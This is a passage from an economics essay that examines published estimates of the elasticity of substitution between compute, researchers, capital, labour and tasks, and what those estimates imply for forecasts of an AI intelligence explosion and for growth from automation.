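Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that compute limits progress only late in an intelligence explosion. He gives several reasons for a higher value than in manufacturing. Economists usually measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. A company with millions of automated researchers could also reorganise its work around them in days or weeks, while a factory might need years. Researchers could also choose the ways of improving AI that need the least compute, since there are many to choose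 from.

He also argues that experiments, not compute, are the scarce input. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. The fixed-compute calculation is therefore too pessimistic if researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments.

His narrow range for σ rests largely on his judgement about the maximum pace of progress. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, so he rejects the values of σ that imply it. This method is consistent, but the resulting σ restates what he and the researchers he consulted already believed about the maximum. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum instead.

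The claim that bottlenecks bind late is also somewhat too strong, given his own numbers. With a hundred times the cognitive labour, the pace rises 10-fold at σ = 1 and 6-fold at σ = 0.83, the bottom of his preferred range. With a thousand times the labour, it rises 32-fold at σ = 1 but only 10-fold at σ = 0.83, about two thirds less.

Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. At the rates of algorithmic progress that *GATE* draws on, that increase would normally take 12 to 22 years, so research would have to run at least 12 times as fast throughout. In the table, this speedup is impossible at σ = 0.71 or below. If compute is two thirds of spending, it is impossible even at σ = 0.83.

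Milder accelerations are easier to reach. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

### Estimates from four AI companies

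Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ between compute and researchers directly. They first show why it matters. If AI can fully replace human researchers and hardware stays fixed, the condition for explosive progress in software depends on σ:

- If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1, where γ is the weight on compute.
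- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1.

With σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. These conditions apply to progress without limit, so software could still improve very quickly for a while before research effort reached its ceiling.

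Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in total. For each company and year, they collected or estimated the number of employees, wages, the rental price of computing power, and the compute used for training. If companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and people, the CES function implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

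The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, is the slope of ln(K/H) against ln(w/r), where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

The second specification replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It adds a term for training compute, T:

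$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma)\ln T+\text{constant}$$

This time the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

The answers differ because one measures the second input as compute, whose price fell, and the other as frontier experiments, whose price rose. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger, an experiment at the frontier costs 50 times as much. In the data, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This means they were replacing people with compute if its price was falling, but if the price of experiments was rising faster than wages, it means they kept paying for experiments because people could not do without them.

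Whitfill and Wu say that the first specification has the better data. But if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, and it changed the estimate completely. That test is weaker than it looks because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second regression therefore uses training compute to explain a ratio that already contains training compute, so its very close fit is partly automatic. The estimate of σ then depends only on whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices, given the size of their training runs.

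The fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in Whitfill and Wu's data. Davidson argues that this number has fallen sharply worldwide over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. If so, the near-zero estimate is hard to believe. The estimate of 2.58 is also unreliable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the decisive threshold in their theory.

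### Elasticities that change as AI improves

An intelligence explosion is hardest to achieve when the supply of compute is fixed, and a growing economy would relax that constraint. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that make one another more productive, and an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

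They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. This is because, in the growth formula from Aghion and colleagues, growth in research effort depends on x/(1 − σ), where x is the rate at which machines take over human tasks. If σ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, machines must take over tasks 40 percent faster to produce the same growth in research effort. That condition is demanding, though, and faster automation helps only with tasks that machines can eventually do.

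Automation can speed up as AI improves, because better AI can take over more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with σ between 0 and 1. It assumes that a 1 percent improvement in technology raises the amount of AI research from each unit of compute by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. As with goods, getting more research from each unit of compute adds almost nothing once AI labour is abundant. The second ceiling formula implies that the shrinking share of human-only tasks then raises research effort by μ/(1 − σ) percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology. The model covers only AI's ability to replace human thinking and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

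Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do not choose a σ at all. They ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable today, and they expect the answer to change. Whitfill and Wu are among the nine authors, who call the earlier estimates of σ inconclusive. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without more people or hardware, if

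$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The last factor is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It is about 6.5. The middle factor, the effect of capabilities on research effort, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point on the index.

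Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is at most about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude, the company's AI model, made them four times as productive, while the benefit in early 2025 was close to zero. Claude gained 16 points in between, and a fourfold increase over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that research effort rises by less than people's productivity does, because people are only one of its inputs. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models. With that share and σ at 0.5, making researchers four times as productive would raise research effort by only a third, or 1.8 percent per point.

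Other uncertainties work in the opposite direction. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that progress was not yet self-sustaining, and it provides little information about the following year.

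σ still matters in this approach, because it determines how the middle factor changes as AI labour becomes plentiful. For companies that minimise costs, the effect of 1 percent more AI labour on research effort equals its share of research spending. If that share starts at one third and AI labour increases a hundredfold while everything else stays the same, the share falls to 0.5 percent at σ = 0.5 but stays at one third at σ = 1. Two companies could measure the same effect today and face very different futures.

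Some early evidence suggests that the returns to more AI labour fall quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding more. The agents' results come from a single run and could reflect a shortage of good ideas instead of a shortage of compute.

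Cunningham and colleagues suggest learning more about σ by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap, but doubling is too small a change for most managers to tell different values of σ apart. If labour and compute have equal weight, doubling labour raises research effort by 33 percent at σ = 0.5, 41 percent at σ = 1 and 46 percent at σ = 2. The gains from ten times the labour would differ more, at 82, 216 and 333 percent.

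### Claude's share of research at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures are a less direct test of research bottlenecks than they first appear. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Despite the increase, the company finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

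Strong complementarity would explain this. If AI supplied unlimited work on 26 percent of research tasks, all equally weighted, and researchers moved freely to the rest, research effort would rise by 54 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 83 percent at σ = 0.5. Doubling it would require a σ of at least about 0.57, or about 0.7 if researchers could not move.

But a high σ fits the figures just as well if AI labour is limited. Suppose Claude does only as much work on the tasks it takes over as people did before, and the researchers it frees spread over the remaining 74 percent. Those remaining tasks then get about 35 percent more labour, and research effort rises by at most that much, whatever the value of σ. Claude may also lead a project under supervision without doing all of its tasks, and the 26 percent may be a smaller share of research costs once compute is included. Inferring σ from the missing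 doubling requires knowing how much AI labour each task receives.

Spending data would help estimate σ only if combined with data on which tasks are automated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the set of automated tasks had stayed the same and AI coding had become cheaper, this growth would suggest that σ is above 1. But OpenAI was probably also giving AI many more tasks, which raises the share even when tasks are complements.

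## The evidence for the elasticity values that modelers use

Few forecasters estimate σ themselves. Most start from published measurements of the capital–labour elasticity, which describes how far firms replace workers with capital when wages rise, and use them to judge how well one task can make up for another. Many of these numbers come from two statistical reviews. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) reviewed US estimates in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, and Gechert, Havranek and colleagues reviewed a larger collection in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*. Forecasters also cite individual studies by Oberfield and Raval (2021) and Young (2025). In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to AI that can do every human task. They call their elasticity value standard in the literature but cite no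 particular study for it.

| Model | Main value of σ | ρ | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | 0.61 | −0.65 | Roughly the middle of Knoblach and colleagues' range |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.5 | −1 | An example within the same range |
| Korinek and Suh | 0.5 | −1 | "Standard in the literature" |
| Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 | 0.5 | −1 | Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), Young |
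| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 0.3 | −2.33 | Gechert and colleagues, Oberfield and Raval, Young |
| Benjamin Jones, for research tasks | 0.5 | −1 | Differences among members of research teams |
| Davidson, for AI research | 0.83 to 1 | −0.2 to 0 | Judgement about the maximum pace of progress |
| Barnett, cautious case | 0.5 | −1 | A paper on food prices |
| Barnett, optimistic case | 10 | 0.9 | US data since 2008, mostly from the pandemic |

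The cluster of values at 0.5 would be stronger evidence if each team had measured σ separately. Two of the models rely on the same review, one relies on convention, and Barnett's 0.5 has nothing to do with automation.

Epoch AI's calculation for *GATE* shows how loosely the evidence determines the elasticity. Its researchers took the ends of Knoblach and colleagues' range, 0.45 and 0.87, converted them to ρ and averaged the results. That average is −0.69, although the paper reports −0.65. Averaging the values of σ instead would have given 0.66, or a ρ of about −0.52. Knoblach and colleagues' review also covers substitution between labour and capital, for which *GATE* uses an elasticity of 1.

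Korinek and Suh's tasks are far smaller than anything in the studies that economists usually cite. They break teaching economic theory, which is a single task in the US government's database of occupations, into steps such as planning, recalling theories, preparing slides and answering students' questions. An elasticity for a whole industry is a poor guide to steps this small. The steps probably substitute for one another less well, since extra slides cannot replace the answer to a question.

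The choice of σ also affects the share of tasks that Korinek and Suh's simulation treats as automated at the start. They set this share at 61 percent so that labour receives 66 percent of income, as in the data. For the same labour share and capital stock, their formula gives a starting share of about 70 percent at σ = 0.3 and about 50 percent at σ = 0.7. If a modeler changes σ but keeps the capital stock and the 61 percent starting share, labour's initial share of income will no longer match the data.

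### How easily firms replace labour with capital

Knoblach and colleagues collected 2,419 estimates of the capital–labour elasticity from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They used a meta-regression, which relates each study's results to its data and methods, to estimate a long-run elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole US economy.

Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and recorded 71 features of how researchers had produced them. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. They attribute this high average to three problems, without which it would be 0.3.

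One problem is publication bias. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.3 and three imprecise studies find −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. A negative elasticity would mean that firms use relatively more labour when it becomes more expensive, so the researcher who finds −0.3 will probably assume a mistake and never publish. The two published results average 0.6. Another problem is that researchers who compare countries can mistake other differences between rich and poor economies for an effect of wages. A third problem is that many studies leave out the rule that cost-minimising firms follow when choosing how much capital to use.

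The 0.3 figure reflects all three corrections, though forecasters sometimes describe it as the average after correcting for publication bias alone. It is a prediction of what a study with none of these problems would find, and it depends on the reviewers' judgement of which methods are best. It is also well below Knoblach and colleagues' range. The disagreement matters for forecasts because, if half of all tasks are automated and displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling on output is more than twice as high at σ = 0.61 as at 0.3.

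The newer estimates fall between those of the two reviews. Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity in US manufacturing at 0.5 to 0.7. Young found a capital–labour elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.5, using US industry accounts that cover capital, labour and the materials and services that firms buy from one another. He estimated a nested CES function, in which one CES function combines some of the inputs and another combines the result with the rest.

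Almost all of this evidence points to a value below 1. Trammell and Korinek think this justifies starting with a CES function with a negative ρ when exploring preliminary hypotheses, though they note that the true value may change over time or with the relative abundance of capital and labour. Forecasters who need a specific number rely much more heavily on the estimates.

### When the estimates are an upper bound

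In Jones and Tonetti's model the capital–labour elasticity is an upper bound on σ, and a little algebra shows how far above σ it can lie. Suppose machines do a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest, with no change in how good either is at its tasks. The ratio of capital to labour that minimises costs is then proportional to

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where w is the wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital. If higher wages also lead firms to automate more tasks, f rises and the measured elasticity is

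$$\varepsilon_{KL}=\sigma+\frac{d\ln\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)}{d\ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)}$$

If σ is 0.3 and machines do half of all tasks, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines raises capital per worker by 2.9 percent, as long as the automated share of tasks stays the same. If firms also automate another 1 percent of all tasks, capital per worker rises by 7.1 percent, and a researcher would measure an elasticity of 0.72. If they instead automate another 0.5 percent, the measured elasticity is 0.51. Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7 is therefore compatible with a σ of 0.3 if firms automate about this much in response to higher wages.

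By this argument, both Epoch AI and Erdil and Besiroglu overstate σ when they take it directly from capital–labour estimates, and so overstate what partial automation would add to output. But nobody has measured the second term in the formula, so the size of the error is unknown. Jones and Tonetti's own value of 0.3 does not follow from the bound either. If 0.3 is the correct capital–labour elasticity, as they take Gechert and colleagues to argue, σ should be below 0.3. If Young is right, σ could be anything up to 0.4 or 0.5.

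The bound also relies on the task model's assumption that machines can fully replace people within each task that firms automate. If every task instead needed one worker and one machine, as a taxi ride needs a driver and a car, firms could not replace labour with capital at all. The capital–labour elasticity would then be zero, even if customers regarded taxi rides and restaurant meals as close substitutes. Real economies contain both kinds of task, and the more common the taxi kind is, the more likely a low capital–labour elasticity is to understate σ.

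The bound can also fail when an estimate covers a short period. Firms can automate few new tasks in a few months, so a short-run estimate should be close to σ. But they also have little time to replace equipment or reorganize work, which can push the estimate below σ. Over ten years, firms can make these adjustments and automate more tasks, both of which raise the estimate.

### Telling substitution apart from technical change

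Even perfect records of wages, capital and labour would not settle the capital–labour elasticity, because technology changes at the same time. If A is the effective productivity of labour and B is that of capital, cost-minimising firms choose

$$\frac{K}{L}=\text{constant}\times\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the capital–labour elasticity. Suppose that over thirty years wages double relative to the cost of capital and capital per worker rises by 80 percent. A researcher who assumes that A and B grew equally fast will conclude that the elasticity is 0.85. But an elasticity of 0.5 fits the same data exactly if A grew 62 percent more than B, and an elasticity of 0.3 fits if A grew 72 percent more. Nobody observes A and B directly, so the data cannot choose between these explanations.

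Researchers therefore have to add assumptions. Some assume that technology improves at a steady rate and infer the elasticity from sudden changes in wages. Others compare places that use the same technology but have different wages, or estimate the production function together with firms' rules for choosing capital and labour. Knoblach and colleagues found that estimates differ mainly because studies model technological change differently, so much of the spread in published values would remain even if researchers collected more estimates of the same kind.

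In a task model, automation raises A and lowers B, so it partly explains the change in A relative to B. Jones and Tonetti calculate that A grew by 2.3 percent a year and B fell by 1.0 percent a year in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. Young had already found that B was falling, and estimates for most of the richer countries in the OECD also show rising labour efficiency and falling capital efficiency, with an elasticity below 1.

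The fall in B is some evidence that tasks are complements. Machines have clearly improved, so something must have outweighed that improvement. Spreading machines over more tasks could have done so, but only if σ is below 1. A decline in general productivity would also lower B, however. Even if σ is below 1, the fall in B doesn't show how far below. The January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, with σ at 0.5, has A growing by 2.4 percent and B falling by 1.2 percent, almost the same as in the March version with σ at 0.3. The calculation hardly depends on σ when the shares of income going to capital and labour are stable, as they roughly were, so it cannot be used to estimate σ.

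Their automation rate of 1.7 percent a year does limit σ somewhat. If σ is above about 0.26, automation's contribution to the growth of A, 1.7/(1 − σ), exceeds the entire 2.3 percent, so people must have become worse at their tasks or other sources of productivity must have declined. The January slides include a calculation with σ at 0.75, which requires this remaining part of productivity to have fallen by at least 4.3 percent a year since 1950. The total loss would be more than 95 percent, which is not credible.

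However, if the true automation rate was half of what ChatGPT's labels imply, the limit on σ rises from 0.26 to about 0.63, and nearly every value in the table of models falls within it.

### Computers' share of income

Computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though a computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti say this is exactly what we should expect if the elasticity is below 1.

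The direction of the change fits a low σ, but its size is hard to reconcile with one unless computers also took over many new tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computing fell by 99 percent relative to other inputs while computers' share fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computers had kept the same tasks throughout, these figures would imply a σ of about 0.92. At σ = 0.3, their share would have fallen below 0.2 percent.

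The missing income has to come from new tasks. At σ = 0.3, computers would have to have gone from doing, say, 3 percent of all tasks to about 35 percent to account for the observed share. At σ = 0.5, an increase to about 18 percent would be enough. Nobody has a good count of the tasks that computers did in 2000 or do now, so although the evidence favours a σ below 1, it doesn't favour 0.3 over 0.5 or even 0.8.

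The starting date exaggerates the decline. The share was about 3.7 percent before the investment boom of the late 1990s, and firms may have bought more computers during the boom than they needed. Measured from before the boom, the fall to 3.0 percent is much smaller and spread over a longer period.

Part of the decline could also come from how statisticians measure the income of computers that firms own. No one pays rent on these machines, so statisticians estimate a rent from interest rates, wear and the expected loss in resale value. If interest rates fall or computers lose value more slowly, the estimated rent falls even if firms use computers exactly as before. Spending may also have moved from hardware to programmers and other services that complement hardware, which would lower the hardware share at any σ. As consumers grew richer, they may also have shifted their spending towards care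 and education, which use less computing.

The data come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres. A rise in the share after 2024 would not refute complementarity, because AI is taking over new tasks while computing gets cheaper. A better test would be to check whether spending on tasks that computers have done for decades, such as payroll or word processing, fell as computing became cheaper.

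### Goods, services and supply chains

Economists have also estimated elasticities between the products of different industries. The largest example is the long shift of workers and spending from goods to services, which fits the Baumol effect if goods and services are complements.

Estimating the elasticity from changes in prices and spending requires separating the effect of prices from the effect of higher incomes. Depending on how much of the change in spending is attributed to each, the same data can imply strong complementarity or none. Suppose services double in price relative to goods and their share of spending rises from 50 to 60 percent. If prices explain the whole increase, the elasticity is about 0.42. If half of the increase happened because people wanted more healthcare and travel as they became richer, the elasticity is about 0.71, and if all of it did, the elasticity is 1.

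Caunedo and Keller (2024) found that improvements built into new capital goods were the main reason workers left agriculture, but accounted for only a third of the movement into services. Because most of the movement into services had other causes, it is a doubtful guide to what happens when AI makes some tasks cheap.

Substitution is much harder inside supply chains. Atalay (2017) examined how US industries buy from one another and found elasticities close to zero. For example, a carmaker does not use fewer windscreens when tyres get cheaper. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) used three values in a well-known model of how shocks spread through the economy: 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from, 0.5 between a firm's own capital and labour on one side and its purchased inputs on the other, and 0.001 among the purchased inputs.

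These elasticities are hard to estimate, but they differ enough between levels to affect how σ should be interpreted. If AI made all legal services cheap, consumers might spend less on something else, and 0.9 would be the relevant value. If AI made only one part of building a house cheap, such as the architect's drawings, a value near zero would be more realistic. Most forecasting models use the same σ for both cases.

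### Remote and on-site work

Barnett reached a far higher estimate by comparing work people can do remotely with work they must do on site. He had the AI model GPT-4o classify tasks as remote or on-site, then fitted a CES function to US data from 2008 onwards. The best fit was an elasticity of about 12, and he used 10 for his optimistic case.

Most of the variation in his data comes from the pandemic, when about a third of the workforce moved online. A published reply to his forecast points out that the tasks that moved were those easiest to do from home. The data therefore reveal little about jobs such as cleaning and firefighting, which did not move. Government stimulus also supported output during those years, which made the switch appear to reduce output less than it did.

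A further problem is that the pandemic mostly changed where people did the same tasks. Accountants who worked from home still produced accounts, which is evidence that home and office are good substitutes as places to do accounting. AI forecasts depend on whether more accounting can make up for too little bricklaying, and few people gave up building work in favor of more accounting during the pandemic.

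The cautious value of 0.5 is no better supported. Barnett took it from a 2015 paper about inflation in developing countries, which used values between about 0.34 and 0.6 for how consumers respond to food prices. Those values were apparently chosen by intuition. The reply argues that 0.5 should not be a lower limit because estimates for supply chains are near zero.

Barnett's critic also makes a theoretical objection, which would apply even if 10 were the correct elasticity today. In a hypothetical economy, accounting firms and bricklaying firms both use some remote and some on-site work. The two are close to perfect complements within each firm, but consumers switch very readily between accounting and bricklaying. The economy-wide elasticity is a weighted average of the low value inside firms and the high value among consumers, so it can start at 10.

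As remote work becomes plentiful, consumers buy more accounting, until they buy hardly any bricklaying and can switch little further. After that, only the low elasticity within accounting firms matters. In the critic's most restrictive example, on-site work initially makes up about 58 percent of all input, and accounting firms need it for 25 percent of their input. Even if the whole economy turned to accounting, output could rise only to 0.58/0.25, or about 2.3 times its starting level. Someone extrapolating from the initial elasticity of 10 would have expected an enormous increase.

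The example proves that a high measured elasticity does not rule out a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the actual economy has one at 2.3. To get an initial elasticity of 10, the critic had to assume an elasticity of 44 among consumers, far above any estimate in this literature. In a milder version with a consumer elasticity of 10, where accounting firms need on-site work for only 1 percent of their input, output still rises about fiftyfold when remote work increases a thousandfold. The results in these examples depend most on how much on-site work the remote-heavy firms cannot do without, and Barnett's data contain no information about that.

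### Attempts to measure σ directly

Direct estimates of the elasticity between tasks are rare. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates it at 1.17, as part of a model of how AI affects jobs and pay. The standard error is 1.64, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2.0 to 4.4. The interval contains every value in the table of models except Barnett's 10, so the estimate is almost no help in choosing among them. The paper calls the parameter poorly identified.

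One of the paper's predictions, that education pays less for skills that people can write down as explicit rules, holds only if σ is above 1. The paper calls such values consistent with earlier research on tasks, while Korinek and Suh call 0.5 standard in the literature. Labour economists often study substitution between types of worker or occupation, whereas growth economists study substitution among all the steps needed to produce the economy's output. Researchers can therefore correctly cite "the literature on tasks" for values of σ either above or below 1.

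*Burning the Bridge* (2026), a model of how AI agents affect countries' incomes, has no empirical estimate of the task elasticity, so it instead checks which conclusions hold at any positive value. For example, if wages are already at the lowest level that workers will accept, a country's income falls when AI agents take over more tasks in industries that don't trade internationally. This method avoids false precision, but it works only for questions about the direction of an effect. It can't determine the size of the output gain from partial automation, which depends too strongly on the elasticity.

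Software development offers the most promising direct evidence so far, because AI has changed one of its tasks much more than the others. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. This gap suggests that something other than writing code, such as deciding what to build or reviewing and testing the code, limits how much finished software developers produce.

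The gap alone does not identify σ, because the result also depends on coding's initial share of the work. If coding was half the cost of the work on a release and the other half of the work stayed the same, a CES function with σ = 0.3 turns 2.8 times the coding into 1.3 times the releases. If coding's share was about 36 percent, the same increases imply a σ of 0.5. If it was a quarter, they imply a σ of about 1, which means no complementarity beyond the Cobb-Douglas case.

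Coding activity is also an imperfect measure of useful code. AI may lead developers to make more changes that accomplish less, which would widen the gap even if reviewing and testing caused no delay. Releases may also lag because teams publish on a fixed schedule, and the 180 percent rise at the upper end and the 30 percent rise in releases may come from different developers. Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies were similarly ambiguous, because the estimate depended on how they measured the second input. The ambiguity should be easier to resolve in software, since companies could record how developers divide their time between writing, reviewing and testing code before and after they adopt AI.

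## Whether one constant elasticity can describe the transition

With better records from software teams, forecasters could estimate the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work when the amount of coding doubles or triples. They would then apply that value to a thousandfold increase, for which nobody has data. This extrapolation is easy to overlook in a CES function because its elasticity is, by definition, the same at every input ratio.

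### Extrapolating beyond the data

Economy-wide modelers have faced this problem for decades, because they estimate a function from a narrow range of observations and then also use it outside that range. *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms* cites a 1981 test in which Reister and Edmonds replaced the CES function in a simple model with a translog function, whose elasticity can change with the input ratio. The two versions behaved very differently away from the starting point.

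Drafting and checking contracts can show how much this matters. Suppose σ is 0.5 until drafting is ten times as plentiful as checking, and then takes some other value. Let X be the amount of drafting and s its share of costs, with checking fixed at one unit. Output then follows from two equations:

$$\frac{d\ln Y}{d\ln X}=s,\qquad \frac{d\ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)}{d\ln X}=1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

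In every row below, cost shares start equal and a tenfold increase in drafting raises output to 1.82. The rows differ only in what happens afterwards.

| σ beyond a tenfold increase | Output at 100 times the drafting | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.14 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.76 | 5.18 | none |
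| 2 | 2.60 | 6.01 | 1,600 | none |

A researcher whose data stop at a tenfold increase would estimate σ at 0.5 and could not tell which row is correct. Still, in defense of a constant elasticity, the first three rows are not far apart. Once drafting is ten times as plentiful, it accounts for only 9 percent of costs, so more of it adds little unless σ rises to about 1. Forecasters who are sure that tasks remain complements at every ratio can therefore extrapolate the constant elasticity fairly safely.

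One constant elasticity may not describe the whole transition, because a constant σ below 1 implies extreme prices. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in drafting makes a check 10,000 times as expensive relative to a draft. Long before prices diverged that far, some clients would accept unchecked contracts and buy insurance against mistakes. The elasticity can also fall as one input becomes plentiful, as it does in the reply to Barnett.

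The elasticity might change with AI's abilities as well as with input quantities. An economist who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI warned that many of its qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ, its substitution parameter, changes over time or differs greatly across the economy. The reviewer cited Ide and Talamàs (2025), in which AI at first does routine tasks and makes experienced workers more valuable, but later supervises or replaces them.

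Early data may also make bottlenecks look tighter than they will prove to be. In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. A lawyer who never drafts contracts may become worse at checking them, so firms let lawyers keep drafting even when software could do it. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more. An elasticity fitted to the first few tasks would understate the later gains, even if the tasks themselves had not changed.

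### Switching to other goods and other methods

When a human task is scarce, buyers can switch to products that use less of it. Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, put the capital–labour elasticity of individual US manufacturing plants at 0.3 to 0.5, compared with the 0.5 to 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval found for manufacturing as a whole. Customers switching products would produce a gap in this direction, since higher wages raise prices most at plants that use a lot of labour. In the wider economy, a family might eat out less and spend more on cheap AI-produced games and films.

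Rising incomes could push spending the other way. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that richer households are likely to want more health care. If nursing still needs nurses, spending may move towards that bottleneck even though cheaper alternatives exist.

Producers can also redesign their methods. Suppose every known way of producing a contract needs fixed amounts of drafting and checking, so that σ is zero within each method. The usual method takes one draft and one check. Another takes ten drafts and a tenth of a check, because software compares the drafts and a person looks only at the points where they disagree. With 100 drafts and one check available, the first method produces one contract and the second produces ten. If firms can choose from a full range of methods in which drafts per contract times checks per contract always equals one, output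 is

$$Y=\sqrt{X_{\text{drafts}}\,X_{\text{checks}}}$$

This is the Cobb-Douglas function, with σ equal to 1, even though no single method allows any substitution.

Charles Jones made this argument two decades before he and Tonetti wrote about weak links. In *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005), he showed that the long-run production function is Cobb-Douglas if the quality of new ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few ideas are far better than the rest. In an earlier draft, Jones attributes the usual estimates to short-run behaviour. On this view, a measured elasticity of 0.5 applies to firms that keep their present methods, and is little guide to what they could do after decades of research.

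The argument concerns capital and labour, and it holds only if people never run out of new methods. If nobody finds a way to produce a contract with less than a fifth of a check, one check can never yield more than five contracts. To get an elasticity of exactly 1, the argument also assumes that how well a method uses one input is unrelated to how well it uses the other. Knoblach and colleagues' long-run estimates remain below 1, although they cover only methods that people have already invented. Redesign is a good reason to expect σ to be higher over 50 years than over five, but it helps much less with forecasts for the early 2030s.

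In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, firms redesign work by giving AI several consecutive steps, even when a person might be the better choice for one of them alone. Output can then grow unevenly as AI improves, because a small improvement may let a firm join two short runs of AI steps into a long one. The paper also finds that firms use AI less in jobs where the steps it can do are scattered among steps it can't.

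### An argument from the Industrial Revolution

Some optimists compare labour today with land in the eighteenth century. Land then supplied food, wool, timber and firewood, and nobody could make more of it. As VoxEU recounts, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth shortly before it began.

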